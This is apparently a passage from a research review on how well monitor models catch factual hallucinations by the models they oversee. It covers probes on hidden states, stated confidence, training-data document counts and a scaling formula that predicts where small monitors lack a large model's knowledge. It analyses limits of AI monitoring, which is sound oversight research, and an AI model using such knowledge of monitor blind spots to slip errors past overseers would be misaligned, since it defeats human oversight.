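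A detector reading another model's text typically came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of a model reading its own. Some of that small loss may come from unfamiliar writing, since each detector was trained only on its own model's text. This effect is probably slight, because in a separate test, a detector built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model performed about as well after training on Llama's text as after training on its own.

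Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every model, though they also had more trainable weights. Every detector did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true things which a smaller detector lacks the knowledge to verify. This would be a direct example of a knowledge gap causing a monitor to fail, but they did not check which entities the detectors got wrong. The detectors may also have done worse because larger models' mistakes are more plausible.

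The labels make such failures harder to see on rare facts. When Claude's search found too little information to decide, the researchers counted the entity as invented. A true but obscure founding year could therefore be labelled "hallucinated", and a detector that wrongly flagged it would be scored as correct. In a check on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

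In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested whether detectors could find the exact token where a hallucination begins, which is a harder task. In their most striking comparison, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 read answers written by Mistral-7B. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that begin a hallucination, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score 0.005 because only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination.

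The best detector on SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.242, and the best on Mistral's own scored 0.221. SmolLM2, the smaller, outside model, gave better results with three of the five detector designs. Those three included a final step that forces the labels into a possible order, so that a hallucination cannot continue before it has begun. Mistral's own hidden states did better with the two simpler designs. The comparison rests on 57 tokens and one training run per design, so a few tokens could reverse it, and Gupta and Buscaldi call it preliminary.

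Outside models had a larger lead on answers written by SmolLM2. A detector built on Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.471, while the same design using SmolLM2's own hidden states scored 0.362. But Gupta and Buscaldi used only ten components of each network, chosen by a rule meant to find the most informative ones. When they later picked ten at random from SmolLM2, the simplest detector using its own hidden states improved from 0.330 to 0.380. A poor selection may therefore have lowered SmolLM2's score in the comparison with outside models, which they did not repeat with random choices.

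This experiment also provides little evidence about memory, because the Mistral answers come from RAGTruth, a collection in which models answer from supplied passages. Finding an unsupported statement in these answers may depend more on comparing them carefully with the passages than on knowledge of the world.

### Asking models how sure they are

Anyone monitoring a closed commercial model cannot read its hidden states and may have to ask it how sure it is. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, did this with 20 models from seven developers. For factual recall, they took 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, removed the passages and asked each model whether it could answer without them. The models mostly agreed on how the questions ranked in difficulty, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

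Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. When one model said it could answer a question and the other said it couldn't, the confident one was only slightly more likely to be right, and the difference vanished once they allowed for one model being better overall. A model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. Mathematics looked like an exception, but they found that some models were solving the problem before saying whether they could.

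This experiment resembles the disagreement test of Ashuach and colleagues, but it used stated confidence instead of hidden states and found no advantage, whereas they found a small one. Both results could be right if hidden states contain private information that models don't use when they describe their confidence. Moran and Whiting found some evidence of unused information. On three of six benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the yes or no that followed. A single yes or no is also a coarse measure, and could easily miss an effect of 0.02 in AUC.

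### Being right and believing oneself right

A probe trained to predict correctness might instead detect something that usually accompanies it, such as the model's belief that its answer is right. Lu separated the two by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the model endorsed or rejected it.

To find a direction for belief, Lu subtracted the average hidden state of rejected answers from that of endorsed answers. He did this once among right answers and once among wrong ones, then averaged the results. He found the direction for correctness the same way, subtracting wrong from right among endorsed answers and again among rejected ones. Lu then applied both directions across subjects, again scoring only the answers that the model had misjudged.

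In all eight combinations of model and subject, the belief direction still separated endorsed from rejected answers, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Results on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were similar. Scores this far below 0.5 suggest that the correctness direction still contained some belief. One possible cause is that a yes-or-no judgement doesn't record how firmly a model endorses an answer, and a model may endorse its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones.

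Lu kept only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly over eight attempts, and only judgements it made with confidence, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often belief and truth conflict in ordinary use. The experiment does suggest that a self-probe's advantage may be better access to what the overseen model believes, which helps a monitor only to the extent that those beliefs are true. Its value for rare facts therefore depends on how often the model is confidently wrong about them.

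### Confident errors and well-known subjects

Cheang and colleagues sorted Llama-3-8B's answers by the popularity of the subject, measured in Wikipedia page views. They also separated guesses unconnected to the subject from errors based on misleading associations, which resemble correct recall inside the model.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Misleading association | Unconnected guess |
|---|---|---|---|
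| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The errors that are hardest to detect from the model's internals fall mainly on well-known subjects. A monitor that could tell perfectly when the model was recalling something, and approved every such answer, would catch 94 of 95 wrong answers on the least popular subjects but 34 of 48 on the most popular.

The answers it passed would be about equally trustworthy in both groups. Of every 100 answers about obscure subjects, it would pass six, and one of those would be wrong, an error rate of 17%. Of every 100 about popular subjects, it would pass 66, and 14 of those would be wrong, an error rate of 21%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the error rate for obscure subjects could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%.

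The best probe on Llama had an AUC of 0.93 for unconnected guesses and 0.69 for misleading associations. Weighting these by how common each error is predicts that a real self-probe would have an AUC of roughly 0.93 for the least popular subjects and 0.86 for the most popular. The calculation assumes that each kind of error is as easy to detect in one popularity group as in another, and it combines results from probes that Cheang and colleagues trained separately. It also covers only the self-probe. An outside model might do better on obscure subjects too, and then the self-knowledge advantage would not grow.

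A model trained to act on its self-knowledge still misses the same errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions where it had been guessing. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it would have guessed, but only 28% of those where misleading associations led it to a wrong answer. That is about the same rate at which it declined questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

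Page views measure how popular a subject is rather than how often a particular fact about it appears, so these results do not quite show that self-knowledge fails on common facts. A model asked about the famous museum's east staircase might give the year of a better-known renovation, and that misleading association would involve a rare fact even though the museum is popular.

### Why the results differ

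The experimental results are more compatible than the papers' conclusions suggest. Like Xiao and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues found no reliable advantage on full sets of questions. They found one only on factual disagreements, which Xiao and colleagues did not score separately. MMLU also mixes factual questions with mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage, so any advantage on factual questions would be diluted.

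It also matters whether the task is to predict a model's behaviour or its errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful for predicting what it would do than explanations from other model families, including stronger models. Part of the benefit may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce no written reasoning, also showed the benefit. A model's behaviour depends on the model alone, but whether its answer is correct also depends on the world, which an outside model may know more about.

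That is why a strong outside model gains so much from seeing the answer. It can compare the answer with its own knowledge and catch mistakes that the overseen model treats as correct. When it sees only the question, it has to estimate how hard the question is, and its extra knowledge helps little.

Seeing the answer helps a monitor less when it never learned the relevant fact. None of these experiments sorted questions by how often the facts appear in training data, so the size of this loss can only be inferred. Xiao and colleagues' results give a rough range, with Qwen's AUC for judging Llama at 0.875 with the response and 0.753 without it. On facts Qwen doesn't know, its AUC would probably fall between the two, because the wording of a response can still reveal doubt even when the monitor can't check the claim.

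## Document counts as predictors of recall

If a monitor loses much of its skill on facts it never learned, an overseer will want to know in advance which facts those are. One approach is to count the documents in the monitor's training data that state each fact. The usual method for counting them across a whole training corpus comes from Kandpal et al. (2022).

### How the counting works

Kandpal and colleagues treat any document that names both Dante and Florence as stating where Dante was born. They count such documents in four steps:

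1. They run an *entity linker* over every document. This program matches names in the text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" receive the same label. Labelling 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on 128 processor cores.
2. They run the same program on each question and its accepted answers. From the answers they take the most common entity (Florence), and from the question they take the entity that appears alongside it in the most documents (Dante).
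3. They count the documents that contain both.
4. They sort the questions into bins of 1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on, and plot the share of questions in each bin that a model answers correctly.

They applied this to TriviaQA and to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The main models were the BLOOM family, with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 20 billion. Accuracy rose with the document count for all of them. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 matching documents and just above 55% of those with 10,000. It still missed more than four in ten questions at the higher count. Some of these misses may be due to strict marking, since an answer had to match an accepted one exactly.

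The questions about rare facts weren't harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at human annotators who answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

### Removing the documents

A stronger test is to delete the documents and see whether the model still learns the fact. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each bin and removed every matching document from C4, a 305-gigabyte web corpus, which deleted about 30% of it. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the remaining documents.

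The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did about equally poorly on questions that had few. The second model also had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse in general. Testing it on questions whose documents remained in the corpus would have shown how much of the drop came from the reduced training, but the paper reports results only for questions whose documents were removed.

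The experiment is good evidence that documents cause recall of common facts. It shows little about rare facts, because the first model knew so few of them that recall could hardly drop.

### The forecast for larger models

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to know rare facts well. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 matching documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extending this trend, they calculated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>), a thousand times fewer, as an example of the scale required. Matching people was a demanding target because they could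 read the relevant text.

No known study has repeated the test on the same questions with current models, but indirect evidence suggests that the forecast was far too pessimistic. In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro could directly recall about 60% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models about facts from web pages that a standard quality filter rejects. The best models gave at least one documented answer to 97–98% of the questions. One of them was Kimi-K3, which has more than a trillion parameters but far fewer than a quadrillion. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because rejected pages can still contain well-known facts, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, which is the subject of one question.

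The forecast varied only model size, while later developers also changed the data and training. When Gottesman and colleagues tested small open models on TriviaQA, Pythia-1.4B, from 2023, scored 25%, while the newer OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, which are about the same size, scored 51% and 55%. On PopQA, which consists mostly of rare facts, the same three models scored only 9%, 14% and 15%. The finding that models know rare facts less well has therefore held up much better than the estimate of what it would take to fix this.

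### Counting mentions instead of names

Many later studies counted documents with plain text searches, which are quicker than entity linking but confuse things that share a name. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses a sentence that calls them "the team". To resolve such cases in LMEnt, their labelled version of English Wikipedia, Gottesman and colleagues combined the links that Wikipedia's editors add, an entity linker, and a program that works out what "he" or "the team" refers to.

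LMEnt compared its entity labels with text searches for 1,000 entities, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the retrieved passages mentioned the entity. The labels found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the type of search. Even when the labels retrieved many passages per entity, over 97% were correct, compared with 84% for searches that used only the exact name and 27% for searches that ignored capitalization and included nicknames. Adding nicknames is a common way to catch missed mentions, but here it introduced more errors than it fixed. LMEnt's drawback is its small corpus, which at 3.6 billion tokens is about a thousandth the size of the corpus used to train OLMo-2.

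Because Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on this text, they knew which facts a model had read at each point in training. They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. For each interval, they counted the passages that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, and recorded which facts the model had started or stopped getting right.

The model was more likely to learn facts with more mentions, but also more likely to forget them. Over all of training, it forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions in an interval and learned 8% of those with 1 to 10. When it learned the most also depended on the kind of fact. It learned the most about people's religions from step 60,000 to 80,000, and the most about which country things are in from step 80,000 to 100,000. A model can therefore recall one fact but not another with the same total count,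 and a monitor may be unable to recall a fact that it could recall halfway through training.

The wording of the mentions may also matter. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or description. There was no such difference among the rarest facts, because all the passages named both.

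### One fact in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the link between document counts and recall in 12 languages. They asked OLMo-7B about the same 1,197 facts in each language, and counted the documents in its training corpus, Dolma, that contained both the subject and the answer in that language. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of recall was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, had reached 0.95 by about 125 billion, and was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion.

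These correlations overstate how well counts predict recall of a single fact. The model either recalls a given fact or doesn't, so a recall probability is an average over a group of facts, and averaging hides the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall of individual facts. For each language, they chose the document count that best separated the recalled facts from the rest. The table shows four of the languages.

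| Language | Cutoff (documents) | Facts predicted correctly | Facts below the cutoff that the model recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

In English, the cutoff's 82% accuracy is only slightly better than predicting that the model recalls every fact, which would be right about 80% of the time. The cutoff was wrong on about 215 English facts, and about 200 of those were facts with more than 108 matching documents that the model failed to recall. Liu and colleagues also chose each cutoff using the same facts they scored it on, which slightly inflates its accuracy.

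In Russian and Arabic, by contrast, nearly all the mistakes were facts that the model recalled even though the document count suggested it wouldn't know them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the model learned in English. As evidence, they found that the model's hidden states for a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since many of the questions were about continents and religions, which have few possible answers. Still, a monitor may have learned a fact about a Russian museum from English documents even if Russian documents hardly mention it, and a count of only the Russian documents would miss this.

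### Where the counts go wrong

A document can mention both halves of a fact without stating it. A page about the provincial museum might contain "1887" because a painting in its collection dates from that year. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were no help.

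This matters most for rare facts. If each matching document has an independent one-in-three chance of stating the fact, a fact with 1,000 matches almost certainly appears in hundreds of documents, while a fact with three matches has a 30% chance of appearing in none. The true chance of finding no statement of a rare fact may be lower, because the one-in-three figure comes mainly from common facts. Gottesman and colleagues note that rare facts tend to appear in more focused passages.

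Counts can also be too low because documents may use nicknames, pronouns, paraphrases or other languages. Kandpal and colleagues left out questions with no matching documents, which also removes any real cases in which the corpus never states the fact. A monitor is most certain to lack the fact in those cases.

Finally, a count of ten might mean ten independent sources or ten copies of one page. Developers also often cut long documents into pieces for training, so a subject and answer in the same document may never appear together in what the model reads. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted pairs in the pieces that OLMo had read and found that whole-document counts were slightly too high. They also found an exception to any simple cutoff, because OLMo-7B, given a few examples first, named the right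 constellation for 84% of stars, though the average star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times.

### Memories that give way

A document count may also predict whether a monitor will stick to what it knows, since a false answer from the overseen model could override a weak memory. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They tested 248 countries, each paired with every wrong capital. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the model gave the real capital. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

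Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with their own model, which was most likely to accept a false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in its training data.

These models were small, and the experiments presented the false statement as background instead of asking the model to check it. A current model with instructions to look for errors would probably do better. But the results suggest that a monitor might miss errors about rare facts it can recall, as well as those it can't, because it might get a fact right if asked directly but not after reading a confident wrong answer.

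### When sources disagree

Sources disagree about many obscure facts, and a single document count for each fact hides this. Pan and colleagues collected 1,094 questions and verified that reliable sources give at least two different answers to each. For example, some sources give 1974 as the year Grameen Bank was founded, and others give 1976. They told 32 models to give every answer they remembered if the models knew that sources disagreed. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts only 52% of the time. On Grameen Bank, 27 models gave only one of the two years, five gave neither or added a wrong year, and none gave both.

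For each question, Pan and colleagues counted the web documents supporting the more common (majority) account and those supporting the less common (minority) one. They then estimated how the results changed when one count was higher and the other stayed the same. The table gives the change in percentage points when the logarithm of a count is higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between questions).

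| More documents for | Gives both accounts | Gives one account | Gives neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The minority account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models are more likely to know some answer when more documents give the majority account, and more likely to know that there are two accounts when more documents give the minority one. The counts come from a public web corpus because most of the models' training data is secret, and the analysis shows only an association. Models may also remember an account without mentioning it. GPT-5.6-Sol gave both accounts 14 percentage points more often when it had time to reason.

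No model in this study judged another's answers, but an invented example shows the risk for monitoring. Suppose that most documents say the provincial museum opened in 1887, while a few, including the town's own archive, say 1889. If the overseen model learned from the archive and answers "1889", a monitor that learned only the majority account will flag the answer as an error, even if it is correct. A high total count of documents about the museum's founding year would suggest that the monitor can judge this answer reliably, even though it never learned the minority account. If both models learned only the majority account and it is wrong, the monitor will approve the mistake. The minority account isn't always better, however. August 27, the less familiar date for Mother Teresa's birth, is the date of her baptism.

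### When only one corpus is open

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so an overseer can usually count documents for at most one of the two models. The count is more useful if that model is the monitor. When few of the monitor's training documents mention the museum together with 1887, the overseer has reason to look up the year instead of relying on the monitor's verdict. If only the overseen model's corpus is open, a low count is a reason to doubt that model's answer, but it is not direct evidence of what the monitor knows.

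When a model's training corpus is closed, researchers usually estimate document counts from an open one. Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking TriviaQA questions by document count gave similar orders across five corpora, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. They used one of these corpora to estimate counts for GPT-3, and Yu and colleagues did something similar for GPT-2. *QuCo-RAG* (2025), a method for deciding when a model should look something up, applies counts from OLMo-2's corpus to Llama, Qwen and GPT models.

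A shared document count can identify facts that both models probably know and facts that both may lack. It is much less useful for finding facts that only one model knows, because it assumes that both were trained on the same number of documents about each fact. Any predicted gap must then come from another difference between the models, such as size, which *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines with topic frequency in a single formula. If only one developer's corpus includes a town directory that mentions a museum, the shared count cannot reveal that difference. The high correlations between counts from different corpora are weak evidence against such differences, because they cover questions with one to more than 100,000 documents. Across that range, the correlations could be high even if the corpora differed in which facts have two documents and which have ten.

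When a model's weights are public but its training data is not, its hidden states can provide some clues about how often facts appeared in that data. Merullo and colleagues measured how closely a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's step from a subject to its answer. The formula worked better for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers often appeared together in training. They built a frequency estimator from OLMo-7B using this result, then tested it on GPT-J, whose training data is also public. For single names, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. But for pairs of subject and answer, which are what matter for fact frequency, Merullo and colleagues consider the method barely better than guessing the average. Even the estimates for single names could be erratic. Princess Diana was mentioned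 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 mentions when the test used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry.

Even with a perfect index of the monitor's corpus, an overseer has to know which pair of subject and answer to count. Suppose the overseen model answers a question about a museum with "1889" when the correct year is 1887. The monitor's ability to catch the error depends on how many documents pair the museum with 1887, but the overseer doesn't know to search for 1887. A search for the museum and 1889 might find nothing, which could mean either that the claim is false or that it is true but rare. The overseer could instead count every document that mentions the museum, but Kandpal and colleagues found that for the rarest facts this count no longer tracked what models know.

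## Where the knowledge of a large and a small model differs most

An overseer who can't count the documents behind a fact may still know roughly how large each model is and how much literature exists on the topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith et al., 2026) combines these two quantities in a formula that predicts a single model's score. Applying the formula to two models shows where their scores should differ most. When a small model oversees a very large one, the difference in scores is greatest on well-covered topics, but the proportion of the larger model's knowledge that the smaller one lacks keeps growing as topics become rarer.

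### References on 24 topics

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. The database OpenAlex lists 8.6 million works on the broadest topic, energy, and 32 on the narrowest, school dropout prevention in rural areas. A model has to memorize a paper's authors and title, as it does a museum's founding year.

An automated service, SourceVerify, checked whether each of the more than 8,900 references was real and accurate, and the model Kimi K2 rated each one's relevance to the topic. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a real paper cited with some wrong details. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never accepted an invented reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper that was cited with at least one error. One member of the team co-founded the service, but the other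 four carried out this comparison.

For 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more works. The weakest models mostly produced filler. For example, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

### Signal and noise

The formula comes from a theory of how models store information. A model represents far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the representations overlap, which is called *superposition*, and interfere. A larger model has more room, which reduces the noise from interference. More training text about a concept strengthens its signal. Recall should succeed when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

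Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a sum, and Smith and colleagues estimated how much each part contributes:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

P is the number of parameters in billions (with the full number, every model would score almost exactly 1), and S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at 0.5. A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to the sum, while a tenfold increase in literature adds 0.46. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,650 times as much literature on the topic.

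The fit uses 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All are *dense*, meaning they apply every parameter to every token. Each model has one score per topic, based on about ten references. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in these scores, and adding the topic count raises this to 60%. Within a single family of models, the two variables explain 74% to 94%.

Other explanations could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't confirm the interference theory. Smith and colleagues also note that their study is observational and that a causal test would require training models on controlled data.

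### Finding the peak

If the overseen model has 405 billion parameters and the monitor has either 70 billion or 8 billion, the formula gives the following scores.

| Works on the topic | 405B model | 70B monitor | 8B monitor | 405B minus 70B | 405B minus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

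Moving from rare topics to common ones, the larger model's score climbs faster at first, so the difference widens. Later its score levels off while the smaller model's is still climbing, and the difference narrows. The peak comes where both scores are rising at the same rate. Because the curve is symmetrical, this happens when one score is as far above 0.5 as the other is below it. Setting the two sums to equal and opposite values gives

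log₁₀ S = (5.19 − 0.74 log₁₀(P₁ × P₂)) / 0.46,

where P₁ and P₂ are the sizes of the two models. For the 8B monitor, the peak is at about 430,000 works, close to the count for infectious disease, and the scores there are 0.78 and 0.22. For the 70B monitor, it is at about 13,000 works, close to the count for malaria prevention, with scores of 0.64 and 0.36.

The peak is broad, particularly for the 8B monitor, whose shortfall is 0.56 at the peak and still 0.51 on a topic with 10,000 works. Doubling the size of both models moves the peak to topics with about a ninth as many works. For two models of around 1.1 trillion parameters each, the peak would be at 32 works, the count for the rarest topic in the experiment. If the experiment used a slightly unequal pair of that size, the difference would keep growing as topics got rarer, all the way to the rarest one.

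That last step extends the formula beyond the models used to fit it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. On the rarest topic, the formula predicts a score of 0.56 for a model of that size, but DeepSeek scored 0.43. On climate change, the prediction of 0.91 was almost exactly right.

### Differences and ratios

The ratio of the 405B model's score to a monitor's keeps rising as topics get rarer, unlike the difference between the scores, which peaks. The 405B model's score is 3.1 times the 8B monitor's on the most common of the three topics in the table, 5.3 times on the middle one and 8.5 times on the rarest. For the 70B monitor, the ratios are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4. On even rarer topics, the ratios would approach limits of about 12 for the 8B monitor and 3 for the 70B monitor.

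If each score is the share of facts that a model knows, and the larger model knows everything the smaller one does, then the table shows what share of the overseen model's knowledge the monitor lacks.

| Works on the topic | Missing from the 70B monitor | Missing from the 8B monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 28% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 81% |
| 32 | 58% | 88% |

The difference in scores helps estimate how many correct answers in a batch of questions a monitor could not confirm. The share is more useful for a single correct answer about a rare topic, because it gives the chance that the monitor lacks the fact. The monitor's own score, rather than either of these numbers, shows where it knows least overall. That score falls as topics get rarer, and the overseen model also makes more mistakes on the rarest topics.

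These shares are also minimums, because they assume that the larger model knows everything the smaller one does. On a topic with 10,000 works, the 405B model would know 62 facts in 100 and the 70B monitor 35. The monitor must lack at least 27 of the 62, and it would lack all 62 if the two models had learned entirely different facts. For a peer monitor of the same size, the formula predicts no difference, even though each model may know many facts that the other lacks.

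### How reliable the peak is

Smith and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the logarithms of model size and topic count. It explained 57% of the variation, almost as much as the S-shaped curve. With a straight line, the difference between two models would be the same on every topic, with no peak. The relationship must bend somewhere because scores can't go below 0 or above 1, but the data are only weak evidence for the S-shaped curve, which produces the peak, over the straight line.

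The position of the peak also depends on the scoring method. Smith and colleagues repeated the fit with a simpler test, whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper, and the formula fit equally well, with coefficients of 2.08, 0.52 and −6.05. With these coefficients, the same derivation moves the peak to considerably rarer topics, from 430,000 works to about 41,000 for the 8B monitor and from 13,000 to about 540 for the 70B monitor. The original score mixes accuracy with relevance and partial credit, so it isn't the probability that a model knows a fact, and a score of 0.5 has no special meaning. The title test is closer to that probability.

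Real models' scores can also be far from the curve. The table compares the formula's average over the 24 topics with the scores Smith and colleagues measured.

| Model | Average predicted by the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B (without reasoning) | 0.17 | 0.05 |

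The formula predicts a difference of 0.25 between the 405B model and a 70B monitor. The measured difference is 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for Llama 3.3 70B, although the two monitors have the same size and developer. Shifting the curves to match the measured averages would move the peak for Llama 3.1 8B from 430,000 works to roughly 60,000. An overseer choosing a monitor would therefore learn more from testing candidates than from comparing their sizes.

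Predictions for models much larger than those tested are less certain still. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, but their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. Rounding could raise that only to about 35 trillion, but statistical uncertainty could explain the difference. Changing the coefficient for size by up to one standard error, with the others fixed, gives answers from 18 to 66 trillion.

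A more basic limitation for monitoring is that each model chose which references to give. The 405B and 8B models were scored on different sets of papers, so the difference in their scores does not directly measure the gap in their knowledge. The 8B model might recognise an obscure paper that it would never suggest.

The topic count is also only a weak proxy for how often a fact appears. A large field contains many papers that hardly anyone mentions, and a tiny field may have one paper that everyone in it cites.

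### Famous papers first

Citation counts come closer to measuring how often text mentions a particular paper. Smith and colleagues looked up how often the real papers that models recalled had been cited. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B base model. Across ten models from four families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a median less than half as high. This fits the idea that larger models know the same famous papers as smaller models, plus some less famous papers.

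A small experiment supports using citations this way. Niimi (2025, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 81 corresponded to real papers. The more citations a real paper had, the more closely GPT-4.1's reference matched its true details (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count), and above about 1,000 citations the match was nearly word for word. The correlation leaves out the 19 references that GPT-4.1 invented, and the experiment tested only one model, so it can't show how two models differ.

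A larger audit found a much weaker link between a model's size and how often the works it references have been cited. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected almost 70,000 references from ten models. Within two families, the larger model's real references had a slightly lower median citation count than the smaller model's. The median was 1,036 for GPT-5-mini and 1,133 for GPT-5-nano, and 630 for Llama 4 Maverick and 675 for Llama 4 Scout. Across families there was no clear pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest medians, 362, and the highest rate of invented references, 57%. GPT-5-mini had one of the highest medians and the lowest rate of invented references, 11%.

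A low median can mean that a model attempts obscure papers, whether or not it remembers them well. A cautious model that cites only famous papers would look less knowledgeable by this measure than it is. The results also depend on the request, since all ten models in Naser's audit invented more references when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones. The citation gradient is good evidence about which papers models of different sizes cite, but weaker evidence about what they could recognise when checking another model's answer.

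### Training models on controlled data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran a causal test that can't be done on finished models. They mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and trained models on the result. Because they controlled how often each biography appeared, they could vary the frequency of the facts separately from model size.

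In one experiment, 1% of the training text consisted of 10,000 biographies, divided into 100 groups that ranged from common to rare. For each model, Gu and colleagues found the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold dropped steadily as models grew, and a model ten times larger could learn facts that appeared about a fourteenth as often.

One explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which is best used where it reduces prediction errors most. For a small model, learning general patterns in web text reduces errors more than memorizing a rarely mentioned person. A larger model has already captured most of those patterns, so it gains more from storing rare facts.

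Whether a model learns a fact depends on the model's size and the rest of its training text, as well as on how many documents state the fact. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. At a higher proportion, the same model did learn them. A small monitor may therefore not know a fact stated in 3,000 documents, although an overseer who found those documents would normally assume that it did.

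The two models' thresholds define a band of frequencies. Both models know facts more frequent than the band, neither knows rarer ones, and only the larger model knows those within it. If the monitor is a tenth of the overseen model's size, the band covers a fourteenfold range of frequencies. As both models grow, the band moves towards rarer facts, as does the peak in Smith's formula. Real facts vary in how hard they are to learn, which would blur the edges of the band and could produce something like the S-shaped curve.

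The two results disagree sharply on how much extra size helps. Making a model ten times larger offsets a fourteenfold drop in fact frequency in the controlled experiment, but a 1,650-fold drop in the amount of literature on a topic in Smith's formula. A likely reason is that when the literature on a topic grows 1,000-fold, the papers a model cites don't become 1,000 times more frequent. The two results would agree if that growth made those papers only about 12 times more frequent. The comparison is rough because the models in the controlled experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and the biographies were much more uniform than real text. But it suggests that the topic counts in Smith's formula can't be read as document counts for individual facts.

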